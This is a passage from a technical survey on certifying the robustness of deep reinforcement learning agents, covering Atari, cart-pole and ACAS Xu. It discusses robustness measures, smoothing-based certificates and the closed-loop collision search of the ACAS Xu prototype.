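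Suppose a game includes 200 states like the one in the top row and two like the one in the bottom row. A verifier would find that the policy isn't robust at any of the 202, though attacks at 99% of them would do almost no harm. An attack limited to two steps would reduce the reward by 2 points if it hit the two critical states, but by 0.02 points if it hit two of the others. The proportion of states at which a policy is robust is therefore a poor measure of how much reward it can lose.

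For a deep Q-network the two quantities are related, because its scores are estimates of the actions' values. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that a learner is more likely to confuse two actions the smaller the gap between their values, but also loses less by choosing the wrong one. If every estimate is within 0.1 of the true value, a value gap of 1 guarantees a margin of at least 0.8. The bottom row of the table would require at least one estimate to be off by 0.4 or more.

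The guarantee applies only to the unaltered input, and the margin between the best action's score and the others can still vanish at a nearby input. The margin also depends on the training method. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) presents training rules that widen it without changing which action is best. If a policy learned by copying an expert's choices, its scores need not estimate values.

Lin and colleagues' preference measures neither quantity directly. If a policy gives its three actions probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, the preference is 0.47 but the margin is zero. Kos and Song point out that several of Pong's six actions are duplicates. The only distinct effects are up, down and nothing. Switching between duplicates violates pointwise robustness, but the paddle moves the same way and the value gap is zero. A verifier for Pong should therefore merge the duplicates before it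 compares scores.

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) tested how well such measures predict real losses in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*. They defined *true criticality* as the expected drop in reward if the agent takes random actions for the next n steps and then returns to its policy. They estimated it by replaying games many times from the same moment, which is too slow to do during play. They then compared these estimates with a version of Lin and colleagues' preference and found a weak, noisy relationship. In Pong, an A3C agent with an average score between 20 and 21 appeared to underestimate the importance of some situations, so the preference was fairly low even though mistakes there caused large drops in reward.

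An attack experiment is unlikely to reveal this problem because it tests only the steps that a measure marks as critical, altering them and checking whether the score falls. Grushin and colleagues observe that such evaluations tend to ignore critical states that the measure misses. Those misses are the more serious errors for someone who can prove robustness at only a limited number of states.

The preference was still useful once the researchers calibrated it against measured losses. For each state, they estimated how many random actions the agent could take before its expected loss exceeded a chosen limit. In the shooting game Beamrider, 47% of an agent's losses occurred in the 5% of states where this number was lowest. An engineer could start by proving robustness in those states.

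### Are decision boundaries the dangerous places?

States near a good expert's decision boundaries are usually not the most dangerous ones, even though a small change there can flip the action.

Suppose the expert is optimal and chooses action a on one side of a boundary and action b on the other. Then Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) is at least zero on the first side and at most zero on the second. If both values are continuous in s, they must be equal on the boundary and nearly equal close to it. If neither value changes by more than L per metre, they differ by at most 2Ld at distance d from the boundary. With L = 0.5 points per metre, taking the wrong action 10 centimetres from the boundary loses at most 0.1 points. This agrees with the judgment of the ACAS Xu experts, who dismissed *DeepSafe*'s border cases as unimportant.

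Pong can violate the continuity assumption. Suppose the paddle can only just reach the ball if it moves up now. If the paddle were one pixel further away, it couldn't reach the ball, so both moves would lose the point and an optimal expert may choose either. If the expert moves down there, its decision changes between two neighboring states, even though the gap in value between the moves is a full point in the first. Random variation in the ball's path would make the value of moving up fall steeply instead of jumping, but L would then be so large that the bound would be of little use.

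The argument also requires an optimal expert. A human driver who brakes at 30 metres out of habit may switch actions at a point where braking and not braking differ considerably in value.

Even with a perfect expert, a flip can do serious harm in three ways.

The network may have a decision boundary where the expert has none. Kos and Song plotted a Pong agent's actions on a two-dimensional slice through the space of possible images around one frame. The slice was fragmented into nearby patches of different actions, even after they merged the duplicate actions. Retraining on perturbed images made the agent more resistant to the attack, but the slice seemed to become even more fragmented. Such boundaries can run through critical states, where the expert's two best actions differ greatly in value but the network's scores are close.

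A perturbation may also flip the decision to a third action. When an obstacle is directly ahead of the navigation robot, left and right may both be worth 10 while forward is worth 0. If the network's scores are 2.0 for left, 1.9 for right and 1.8 for forward, a small perturbation could produce either of the other actions. Switching to right would lose no value, but switching to forward would lose 10, and the boundary argument covers only the switch to right.

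Lastly, the action may flip repeatedly, so the navigation robot could alternate between left and right until it hits an obstacle. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) objects that the usual gap measures only the loss from departing from the best action once. Suppose an obstacle three cells wide is centred four steps ahead of a robot. At each step the robot moves one cell forward and one cell left or right, and to avoid the obstacle it must end up at least two cells from the centre line. If it alternates between left and right, it is back on the centre line after four steps and crashes.

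The first three moves cause no loss, because the robot can still get round the obstacle after each of them. After the third, it is one cell to the left of the centre line with one step to go. Another move to the left would clear the obstacle, so the last move, to the right, causes the whole loss. As Bastani and colleagues' result implies, the value gaps along the run add up to the loss from the crash, but judging by the gap at the starting state alone, flips would seem harmless. The oscillating paddle in toy Pong had a similar problem.

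Grushin and colleagues found the same effect of repetition in Beamrider. A single random action rarely mattered unless the calibrated preference was above 5, but 16 in a row caused noticeable losses even when the preference was only 1.

### When an unchanged action is the mistake

Suppose an expert driver brakes whenever an obstacle is less than 30 metres away. In the known state the obstacle is 30.5 metres away, and we try to prove pointwise robustness with a radius of 1 metre. The ball runs from 29.5 to 31.5 metres, and the expert brakes in the lowest quarter of it.

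A policy that copies the expert perfectly fails this check. The verifier can return 29.9 metres as a counterexample, even though the expert would also brake there. A policy that passes must differ from the expert somewhere in the ball, because driving on throughout is wrong below 30 metres and braking throughout is wrong at 30 metres and above, including at the known state. A policy can be robust and match the expert throughout the ball only if the radius is at most 0.5 metres.

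The consequences depend on how far the ball extends past the expert's boundary. At 20 metres per second, with a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop, so driving on at 29.5 metres still leaves 4.5 metres to spare. A ball with a radius of 6 metres would reach down to 24.5 metres, where the car can no longer stop in time. Proving that the policy drives on throughout that larger ball would therefore prove that it causes a collision.

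If the ball instead represents sensor error, the policy cannot follow the expert's rule exactly. A reading of 29.9 metres could come from a true distance of 30.5 metres, where the expert drives on, or 29.9 metres, where it brakes. Because the policy receives the same input in both cases, it must choose the same action. With an error of up to 1 metre, a cautious engineer would make the policy brake at any reading below 31 metres and accept some unnecessary braking.

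Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) study this problem for images in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They distinguish *sensitivity* errors, where the classifier's answer changes but the right answer doesn't, from *invariance* errors, where the right answer changes but the classifier's doesn't. A proof of pointwise robustness rules out only sensitivity errors. If it covers a radius larger than the distance to the nearest input with a different right answer, it guarantees an invariance error.

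Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits that was certified for an L∞ radius of 0.4, meaning that each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 87% of the test images, the classifier provably kept the correct label under any such change. The researchers used an automated method to alter 100 images within this limit, trying to turn each digit into a different one, and asked people which digits they saw. The classifier gave the original label for 96% of the altered images but agreed with the people on only 63%. For 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with the people on 12%.

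People saw a different digit in 37% of the automatically altered images and 88% of the ones altered by hand, but the classifier hardly ever changed its answer. The proof was correct, but the assumption that every image in the ball shows the same digit was false.

Training for robustness made invariance errors more common. Among images within a radius of 0.3 where people saw a new digit, an ordinary network agreed with them 33% of the time, while a network trained to resist changes of that size never agreed with them. Even networks trained with radii below 0.1 made more of these errors than ordinary networks.

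Choosing a smaller radius avoids guaranteed invariance errors but leaves other changes unprotected. At 30.5 metres, a robustness radius below 0.5 metres does not cover 40 metres, where the expert also drives on. A region from 30 metres upwards would fit the expert's rule much better than a ball, but we can draw it only because we already know the rule. An ideal distance measure would always put inputs with the same right answer closer together than inputs with different right answers. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because one could use it to classify any input by copying the label of the nearest known example.

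Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that a perturbation seldom changes which action is optimal for game-playing and robot-control agents, and that the states where it does make up almost none of the state space in complex tasks. They prove that if these states are excluded, an optimal policy is also the most robust one, so there is no trade-off between optimality and robustness.

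That is plausible for faint pixel noise, which doesn't move the ball in Pong. It doesn't apply to SHIFT's images, which can call for a different action than the real scene. Li and colleagues' own method, CAR-DQN, lost nearly every point in Pong under SHIFT. For physical inputs, the share of exceptional states depends on the radius. If distances run from 0 to 100 metres, 2% are within 1 metre of the driver's threshold and 20% are within 10 metres. A car approaching an obstacle from beyond that band also has to pass through it every time.

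## Deep reinforcement learning agents certified step by step

Every proof described so far covers states chosen in advance, such as five arbitrary encounters for ACAS Xu or five random moments in Pong. A deployed agent soon reaches states outside any such list. But bound propagation (the layer-by-layer method from the ACAS Xu section) takes only a millisecond or two on a small network, so an agent can run it at every step, on the ball around its latest observation.

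The ball is now centred on the observation, and the true state is unknown. If the sensor's error is at most ε, the true state lies somewhere in the ball. A warning that a decision isn't robust doesn't identify which action the agent should take instead.

### Taking the action with the best worst case

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed how a trained deep Q-network picks its action. Their method, CARRL, computes a lower bound on each action's Q-value over the whole ball around the observed state and takes the action with the highest lower bound.

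Suppose action a₁ scores 7 at the observed state and between 2 and 9 across the ball, while a₂ scores 5 at the observed state and between 4 and 6 across the ball. The ordinary network chooses a₁, but CARRL chooses a₂ because it scores at least 4 anywhere in the ball, while a₁ could score as low as 2.

CARRL also bounds how much worse this choice can be than the best action. No action is worth more than 9 in the true state and a₂ is worth at least 4, so the difference is at most 5. Everett and colleagues call this bound a certificate of sub-optimality. CARRL doesn't always choose the action with the smallest bound. Here, a₁ is at most 6 − 2 = 4 worse than a₂, so an engineer who wants to minimize the largest possible regret should prefer a₁, even though a₂ has the better worst outcome.

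None of this proves pointwise robustness, because CARRL's choice depends on the observation and can switch between two observations that are very close together. The same bounds prove that the ordinary choice is robust if the ranges don't overlap. For example, if the value of a₁ ranged from 6.5 to 9, a₁ would have a higher value than a₂ everywhere in the ball.

CARRL accepts a separate tolerance for each input, so inputs measured in metres and radians don't have to share one. An input that the agent knows exactly gets a tolerance of zero. CARRL makes a larger assumption by treating the network's scores as the true values of the actions. If the scores contain errors, Everett and colleagues suggest widening every action's score range by the network's largest error. The chosen action stays the same because all the lower bounds fall by the same amount, but the certificate becomes weaker, and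 in practice nobody knows the largest error.

### Cart-pole, pedestrians and Pong

In the cart-pole task, a small network with two layers of four units scored the maximum of 200 steps when its readings were accurate. When an attacker altered all four inputs by up to 0.075, its score fell to 105. For the pole's angle, that is 0.075 radians, or 4.3 degrees, and a run ends when the pole tilts by 12 degrees. CARRL with a radius of 0.1 restored the full 200 steps. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the same researchers' first paper on the method, reports a partial recovery under random noise of size 0.25. The plain network's score fell from 199 to 141, and CARRL brought it back to 180.

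The attack in the first experiment was designed against the plain network. It takes one gradient step towards the observation that would make an ordinary agent choose its worst action. An attacker who knew the agent used CARRL might do more damage, though the certificates would still hold.

The second task was to steer around a pedestrian. The agent moves at 1 metre per second and chooses among 11 changes of heading, up to 30 degrees either way. Its reward is 1 for reaching its goal, -0.25 for a collision and 0 if it never arrives. Only the reading of the pedestrian's position was inaccurate. Collisions became rarer as the radius increased. The average reward rose until the radius was about 0.1 and dropped sharply beyond about 0.2. At a radius of 2, the agent moved away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal, even with perfect readings.

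Some of this caution is reasonable because a larger ball contains worse states, but some comes from loose bounds. For one action in a large ball, Everett and colleagues found a lowest value of 0.3 by dense sampling, while the computed lower bound was 0.16. A very cautious agent also reaches states unlike those in its training data, where the network's values are less reliable.

Tighter bounds can help when the ball is large. A later tutorial, *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021), describes splitting the ball into cells and bounding each one, and reports that better analysis makes controllers less cautious. Tighter bounds hardly matter when the ball is small. When Everett and colleagues compared their quick bounds with a slower linear program, the two led to the same action on more than 99% of steps for radii below 0.1. With the quick bounds, each decision took 0.68 milliseconds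 on cart-pole and 1.85 on the pedestrian task, compared with 0.24 and 0.30 without bounds.

In the Pong experiments, an attacker moved the image of the ball down by up to 7 pixels, so that the agent placed its paddle too low. Instead of using a norm ball, CARRL ran the network once for every position the ball could really have had, and took the action whose lowest value across those positions was highest. This calculation is exact because there are few enough positions to check them all. Over 50 games per setting, the score was highest when CARRL allowed for about as many pixels as the attacker used. The defence works because its model of the attack is correct, including the direction. It would not protect against an attacker who removed the ball from the picture, as SHIFT can.

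### Training agents that are easier to certify

CARRL does not change the network. If small perturbations make the scores vary widely, every lower bound is poor and the agent can only choose the action with the least bad bound. Other researchers changed the training so that the scores vary less.

SA-DQN (Zhang et al., 2020) trains a deep Q-network as usual but adds a penalty if a perturbation within the ball could give another action a higher Q-value than the original best action. One version searches for the worst perturbation by following gradients, but it can miss the worst case. Another uses a convex relaxation to bound the effect of all perturbations at once, so a low penalty is evidence that a verifier will succeed.

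RADIAL, by Oikarinen and colleagues, trains the agent by reducing an upper bound on the training loss over all perturbations in the ball. For Atari, both methods trained against changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, which is one grey level. RADIAL increased the radius gradually from zero during training.

Researchers run the agent through a game, try to certify its action at every step, and report the share of steps at which they succeed. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) call this share the certified ratio in *CROP*. Like any share of robust states, it is a poor measure of how much reward the agent can lose.

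For policies that output a quantity, such as a steering angle, training can try to keep the set of possible outputs small. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) pass an entire ball of observations through the network at each training step. They enclose the possible actions in a zonotope, a shape defined by a centre and a list of directions in which a point can move away from it. The agent carries out the action at the centre, and training improves that action while penalising the size of the zonotope.

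The penalty for the network that estimates rewards is proportional to the logarithm of the set's width, so halving the width reduces the loss by the same amount whether the set is large or small. Each point in the set gets its own gradient, which pulls that point towards the centre. Smaller sets also make verification easier, because verifiers lose precision when they pass large sets through a network.

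Wendl and colleagues report that they could verify their set-trained agents for perturbations up to 9 times larger than they could for agents from standard reinforcement learning, whose training ignored perturbations. This is among the strongest recent results, and it held with several different verification tools. In a navigation task, small perturbations steered the standard agent into an obstacle, while the set-trained agent provably avoided it.

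### Smoothing the scores with noise

Bound propagation gives looser bounds as networks get deeper, and the usual Atari networks take thousands of pixels as input. *CROP* instead uses only the network's outputs. It adds random noise to the observation many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and averages the scores for each action. The agent takes the action with the highest average. The certificate relies on these averages changing slowly as the observation changes, even if the original scores change abruptly.

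The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for each input. Let V_min and V_max be limits on the network's scores, which the program enforces by clipping anything outside them. Rescale the averages so that V_min becomes 0 and V_max becomes 1. If the best action then has average q₁ and the second-best has q₂, the smoothed policy's action is the same throughout an L₂ ball of radius

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)),

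where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The formula follows from bounds on averages under Gaussian noise. If a function with values between 0 and 1 has average q around one point, its average around a point at distance d is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − d/σ) and at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + d/σ). In the worst case, the best action's average falls and the second-best action's rises as fast as these bounds allow, and the two become equal at distance r.

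If scores range from 0 to 10 and average 8 for the best action and 6 for the next, then q₁ = 0.8, q₂ = 0.6, and r = 0.294σ. At that distance, the two actions could tie at an average of 7.08. With σ = 0.1, the radius is 0.029, which would allow one pixel to change by about 7 grey levels or 56 pixels to change by one level each.

The radius is proportional to the noise level σ, but more noise also shrinks the differences between the actions' averages. If σ is so large that the noise hides the ball, the averages are nearly equal and the radius shrinks towards zero. The best σ therefore depends on the game and on how the network was trained.

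Nobody can compute the averages exactly, so Wu and colleagues estimated them from 10,000 noisy copies per step. They allowed for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. At 95% confidence, the allowance is 1.2% of the range from V_min to V_max, which reduces the radius in the example from 0.294σ to 0.257σ. If the averages for the two best actions differ by less than 2.4% of the range, the method gives no certificate.

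The certificate covers the smoothed policy, not the original network. As with the decision tree copied from the Pong expert, the solution is to deploy the certified policy, which here takes 10,000 network evaluations per decision instead of one. The deployed agent can still differ slightly from the certified policy because it estimates the averages by sampling. Near the edge of the certified ball, the true averages of two actions can be almost equal, and a sampling error can reverse their order.

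### What the Atari experiments found

Wu and colleagues certified agents trained by different methods on Pong and Freeway, over ten games of 500 steps each. RADIAL had the largest radii on Freeway for every amount of noise up to σ = 1. The convex version of SA-DQN was best on Pong. Plain training, training with random noise and training on attacked images gave smaller radii on Freeway, and adding more noise didn't increase them.

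Smoothing with σ as high as 4 did not reduce the reward that agents trained with RADIAL and SA-DQN earned on Freeway. Between σ = 1 and σ = 4, the certified radius rose fastest for the gradient version of SA-DQN and fell slightly for RADIAL.

Agents tolerate much less noise in Pong, where a suitable σ is between 0.01 and 0.03 for nearly all methods. With 10,000 samples, the certified radius is at most about 2.25σ, or 0.07 when σ = 0.03, even if the chosen action has the highest possible average and the others have the lowest. Changing every pixel of an 84-by-84 image by one grey level is an L₂ distance of 0.33. Smoothing at these noise levels therefore can't certify any Pong decision against the full range of changes that SA-DQN and RADIAL agents were trained for.

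The radius rises and falls in a regular cycle during a game of Pong. It is small while the ball flies towards the opponent, grows after the opponent returns it, and rises quickly as the ball approaches the agent's paddle. This pattern is expected if the scores estimate value well, since the margin then reflects how much the choice of move matters. A changed action therefore does little harm at most of the uncertified steps, so the certified ratio makes the agent look worse than it is.

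### When certified steps make a certified run

Certificates for each step can together give a guarantee about an entire run if the environment is deterministic and the perturbations affect only the agent's observations.

Let F be the rule that gives the next state, so that sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ). An expert has completed a safe run through the states e₀, e₁, …, e_T, taking action bₜ in state eₜ. Suppose that:

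- the agent starts in exactly the expert's first state, e₀
- at every step, its observation is within ε of the true state
- at each eₜ with t < T, the policy chooses bₜ and is pointwise robust with radius ε.

Then the agent goes through exactly the same states as the expert, whatever the perturbations are.

The proof is by induction. The agent's state at step 0 is e₀ by assumption. If its state at step t is eₜ, then its observation is within ε of eₜ, where the policy always chooses bₜ. The next state is therefore F(eₜ, bₜ) = eₜ₊₁. So the agent's state equals the expert's at every step, and since the expert's run was safe, the agent's is too.

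This needs only T certificates, one per decision, and it holds however clever the attacker is and however badly the policy behaves elsewhere. Wu and colleagues use the same argument without an expert. They run the smoothed policy without perturbation and take the smallest certified radius along that run. Any perturbation below that radius leaves every action, and so the total reward, unchanged.

Step-by-step certification covers a whole run only if every step has a certificate and every perturbation stays within ε, and both conditions get harder to meet as the run gets longer. If a verifier certifies each step independently with probability 99%, only 13% of 200-step runs have a certificate at every step. For a sensor with Gaussian error, Everett and colleagues suggest a radius of two standard deviations, which gives 95% confidence for a single reading. The chance that 100 independent readings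 all stay within that radius is about 1%. With a radius of four standard deviations, it is 99.4%.

Changes of action also limit the radius ε. Leino and colleagues' result implies that two states with different actions can both be robust with radius ε only if they are more than 2ε apart, so the state must move by more than 2ε in a single step whenever the expert switches actions. If position is the only input, a robot that travels at 1 metre per second and decides ten times a second moves 10 centimetres per step, so ε has to be less than 5 centimetres. If the same robot, with the same sensor, decides a hundred times a second, ε has to be less than half a centimetre.

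The true starting state must also match e₀ exactly. If the robot physically begins a centimetre to the left, the induction fails at the first step, because the displacement changes later states even when the actions stay the same.

### A lower bound on reward when some actions change

An agent may still do well even if a perturbation larger than the smallest radius on a run changes an action. *CROP* includes a search for a lower bound on the agent's total reward under perturbations of size ε. At each state, the search computes which actions such a perturbation could produce, tries all of them, and continues until every possible run has ended. The bound is the lowest total reward among these runs.

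Suppose an unperturbed run has three decisions, with radii of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, and earns 3 points. For ε below 0.2, no action can change, so the bound is 3. At ε = 0.2, the second action can change, which leads to a new third state with a radius of 0.3. That run earns 2 points, so the bound drops to 2. Once ε reaches 0.3, the last action of the new run can also change. If the agent then earns nothing, the bound drops to 0.

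The search quickly becomes expensive. Twenty decisions with two possible actions each can produce about a million runs. Wu and colleagues limited the Atari runs to 200 steps and the runs on cart-pole and a motorway driving task to 10. Ten steps is little for cart-pole, where König and colleagues found a policy that passed a ten-step check and still failed from some starting states. To let the search abandon branches early, they also counted a lost ball as zero instead of a negative score. (They describe this as a change to Freeway, but only Pong has a ball to lose.)

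On Freeway, the lower bound on reward often equaled the reward under an actual attack, so it could not have been higher. On Pong, the bound was above zero only for small σ and small perturbations. Some agents that did equally well under attack had very different bounds.

Each bound applies to one starting state and relies on the sampled averages being accurate at every state where the search considers an attack. Wu and colleagues give the overall confidence as (1 − α)ᴺ for N such states, where α is the chance of error at one of them. They set α to 5%, which gives a confidence of 60% for N = 10 and 0.6% for N = 100. They argue that N is usually small because real attackers can alter only a few steps, but the attacker they describe alters every step.

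The remedy is cheap. To get 95% confidence over 200 states, α has to be about 0.00025, which takes 2.8 times as many samples for the same precision. (Strictly, it takes somewhat more, since each certificate needs an error bound for at least two actions.)

*CROP* also gives a reward bound that avoids the search. The agent adds a random noise vector to each observation, and the analysis treats the noise in all H steps as a single long vector. Perturbations of size ε at every step add up to a distance of at most ε√H. The median reward under attack is then at least the Φ(−ε√H/σ) quantile of the reward without attack. For 500 steps, σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.005, this is the 13th percentile. With 10,000 simulated runs of this length, the method gives no bound once ε exceeds about 0.15σ.

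A similar bound on the average reward is much weaker. With the same numbers and a score between −21 and 21, it would subtract 37 points. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, neither bound holds against an attacker who chooses each perturbation after seeing how the run has gone so far, though the guarantee from the search does.

The confidence in these results refers to sampling error. PT-LiRPA, a 2025 method described in a survey by Marzari and colleagues, uses probability differently. It combines linear bounds with sampling to put an upper limit on the probability that the policy picks an unsafe action somewhere in the ball, without assuming a particular kind of noise. This makes larger networks manageable, but it allows a small set of observations that lead to unsafe actions, and an attacker would look for them.

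### Random dynamics

If chance affects the next state, the induction fails at the step from eₜ to eₜ₊₁. The agent still takes the expert's action, but it may reach an uncertified state that the expert never visited. Suppose the expert's robot moved 10 centimetres in one step, but the floor is so slippery that the same command can move it anywhere from 8 to 12 centimetres. After one step, the agent is almost certainly in a state outside the expert's run. Atari avoids this problem only because the version that Wu and colleagues used fixes all its randomness with a seed at the start of each game.

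A weaker guarantee holds when the policy is not robust at every state it visits. Let p be the probability that an unperturbed run visits at least one state where the policy is not robust with radius ε. A perturbed run and an unperturbed run with the same start and the same chance events are identical until they reach such a state. Perturbations can therefore turn a success into a failure only in runs that reach one, so they raise the probability of failure by at most p.

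An engineer can estimate p, the probability that a run includes a state where the action cannot be certified, by simulating runs and checking every state. If the action is certified at every state of 1,000 independent runs, p is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The estimate is only as accurate as the simulator, and the policy's ordinary failure rate must be added to p to bound the total failure rate.

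For many controllers p will be large. The policy isn't robust in a band that extends ε to each side of every decision boundary. If the slippery robot advances about 10 centimetres per step and ε is 1 centimetre, it has roughly a 20% chance of landing in any given band it crosses. If its action changes ten times on the way, about 89% of runs would include at least one uncertified state. Many of those states may be harmless, as in Pong, but the argument above includes them all.

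Certificates on value, like CARRL's, don't require the agent to stay on a known run. The result that Bastani and colleagues used for VIPER shows that the expected reward an agent loses equals the expected sum of its value gaps, even when the dynamics are random. CARRL limits the gap at each step, so the sum of its certificates limits the total loss if the network's values are correct. The limit in the earlier example was 5 for one decision, so ten such decisions would allow a loss of 50, even though no action was worth more than 9 to begin with.

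## Collisions in the full ACAS Xu loop

Katz and colleagues proved properties of single advisories. But whether ACAS Xu prevents collisions depends on the advisories it gives over a minute or more and on how the aircraft moves in response. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) did a *closed-loop* analysis, which covers the networks and the motion of both aircraft together. They tried to prove the system safe but found collisions, usually within a minute of computation.

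Their assumptions favour the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Because these conditions rule out other causes, a collision is strong evidence against the system. Proving that no collision occurs under them would be weaker evidence that the system is safe, since real intruders turn and real sensors make errors.

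A state is unsafe if the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and the time to loss of vertical separation, τ, is zero. This is called a "near mid-air collision" in aviation, shortened here to "collision". Each run starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, just outside the system's range. The aircraft carrying the system (the "ownship") flies at a constant speed between 100 and 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder flies at up to 1,200 feet per second. The networks issue an advisory every second. Either the two aircraft stay at the same altitude, or τ counts down by one each second.

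### Searching backwards from a collision

The set of possible starts is enormous, but the unsafe set is only a circle 1,000 feet across. Bak and Tran therefore worked backwards from it:

1. They *quantised* the state, which means that a program rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network runs. At first, the grid cells were 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees wide. A rounded state has finitely many values, so running the network on each one shows exactly what it does, whatever its size or design.
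2. They divided the unsafe set into pieces. There were 4 position cells, 11 speeds for the ownship, 12 for the intruder, 240 headings, 5 possible last advisories and 2 vertical cases, or 1,267,200 pieces in all.
3. For each piece, the program undoes one second of flight. With a fixed advisory, their equations for one second of motion are linear and reversible, so this gives the exact set of earlier states.
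4. The program runs the networks on every grid cell that overlaps the earlier set. It keeps a cell only if the output is the advisory that it assumed when it undid the motion.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 on the cells it kept. If no cells remain, no run can reach that piece of the unsafe set. If a cell lies beyond 60,760 feet, the rounded system has a run that ends in a collision.
6. The program then replays that run without rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the original system is unsafe. Otherwise the program makes the grid finer and searches again.

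Bak and Tran prove that this refinement eventually either finds a collision in the original system or proves some rounded version safe. A safety proof for a rounded version doesn't apply to the original networks, because they may choose a different advisory at other points in a cell.

### Four encounters

All four of these collisions occur in the original system, without rounding. Speeds are in feet per second.

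| Encounter | Ownship's speed | Intruder's speed | Altitude | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 1,113 | Same | 58 seconds |
| B | 114 | 1,100 | Same | 61 seconds |
| C | 964 | 1,198 | τ falls from 75 to 0 | 75 seconds |
| D | 111 | 390 | Same | 159 seconds |

In encounter A, the network advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range and keeps advising turns until the collision, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this, which would probably require retraining the networks.

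Encounter B is more worrying. The intruder approaches from behind, and the ownship is already moving clear of its path. The network then advises a weak right turn 47 times in a row, which brings the ownship back into the intruder's path, and they end up 254 feet apart. The starting positions and speeds imply that the aircraft would have passed about 4,250 feet apart if the ownship had flown straight. The usual measure of a collision-avoidance system compares the number of collisions with and without it over many simulations, so a system can do well while causing some collisions.

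Encounter C only just counts as a collision, with a final separation of 498.5 feet. In encounter D, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, as the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision. A pointwise check could easily miss the jump, because a small ball around an input of −179.9 degrees contains no inputs near 179.9 degrees.

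Random simulation rarely finds such runs. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each. They found about 17 collisions per batch at equal altitude and 0.07 per batch with τ counting down. In the equal-altitude collisions, the ownship never flew faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with the ownship flying at 882 feet per second.

### Where the proof succeeded

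Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With cells of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, they proved the rounded system safe for every intruder speed in the range. The proof covered 3.7 million pieces and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The proof failed for ownship speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and they found encounter C after refining the grid.

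A speed of 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, which is faster than an airliner cruises, so the proof covers few unmanned aircraft. Bak and Tran also proved the rounded system safe at one pair of low speeds, 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder. That proof took 61 seconds.

Both proofs apply only to the version with rounding. An operator could deploy that version, which would behave like a large lookup table that computes its entries on demand. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 1,100 feet per second, get 2,200 feet closer between checks, so they could cross the whole unsafe circle undetected. Bak and Tran say that enlarging the sets of states would extend the method to continuous time. The gaps between checks don't invalidate the collisions they found.

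### Proved decisions, unsafe runs

Researchers had proved properties of single decisions for these networks, but the full loop was still unsafe. If a rule required the network to advise a turn when an intruder threatens, the network in Encounter A would satisfy it at every second from the moment the intruder came into range, and the aircraft would still collide. Each of the ten ACAS Xu properties in the contest that Ladner and colleagues describe also concerns a single output of a network.

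The rounded system is an even clearer example, because it collides although its policy is pointwise robust at the centre of every cell across the whole operating range. For a given previous advisory and τ, rounding gives every state in a cell the same advisory, so no verifier is needed to establish this robustness. With the first grid, it holds for changes of up to 250 feet in relative position, 50 feet per second in speed and 0.75 degrees in angle.

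The collisions do not show that the original networks were pointwise robust at every state along the way. Near the end of encounter B, the same network advises a weak right turn at 8,639 feet and a strong right turn one second later, at 7,604 feet. If we rescale each input so its full range has length 1, these two states are 0.017 apart in the L∞ norm. By Leino and colleagues' result, they cannot both be robust with a radius of 0.01, the smallest Katz and colleagues tried (if their scaling was similar).

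The collisions also don't show that the operational ACAS Xu is unsafe. Bak and Tran analysed an early prototype of the compressed networks, not the lookup table, so we can't tell from their results whether the table would have avoided these collisions. The system has developed since then. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites minimum performance standards for ACAS Xu from RTCA, a US avionics standards body.

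### How a run escapes its certificates

A policy that always goes straight has an infinite maximum safe radius at every state. If it controls a robot that starts 10 metres from a wall, facing it, and moves 1 metre per step, the robot hits the wall on the tenth step. Every robustness certificate for this policy is correct, because the decision never changes, but the certificates don't cover collisions.

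A run can also leave the states that the certificates cover. Suppose an engineer proves that a policy repeats the expert's action within 0.05 of every state on a safe run. A crosswind that the expert never encountered then pushes the robot sideways by 0.02 per step. After three steps, the robot is 0.06 from the expert's path and outside every certified region, so the certificates no longer guarantee which action the policy will take.

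Even without wind, a small displacement at the start can grow. Let the state be a single number that changes according to

sₜ₊₁ = 1.1sₜ + aₜ,

where aₜ is the action. The expert starts at 0, always chooses the action 0 and stays where it is. The policy also chooses 0 everywhere within 0.05 of that state. If the robot starts at 0.01, it takes exactly the same actions as the expert, but its displacement grows by 10% per step. After 16 steps it is 0.046, and on step 17 it reaches 0.0505 and leaves the ball. Doubling the certified radius to 0.1 delays this only until step 25.

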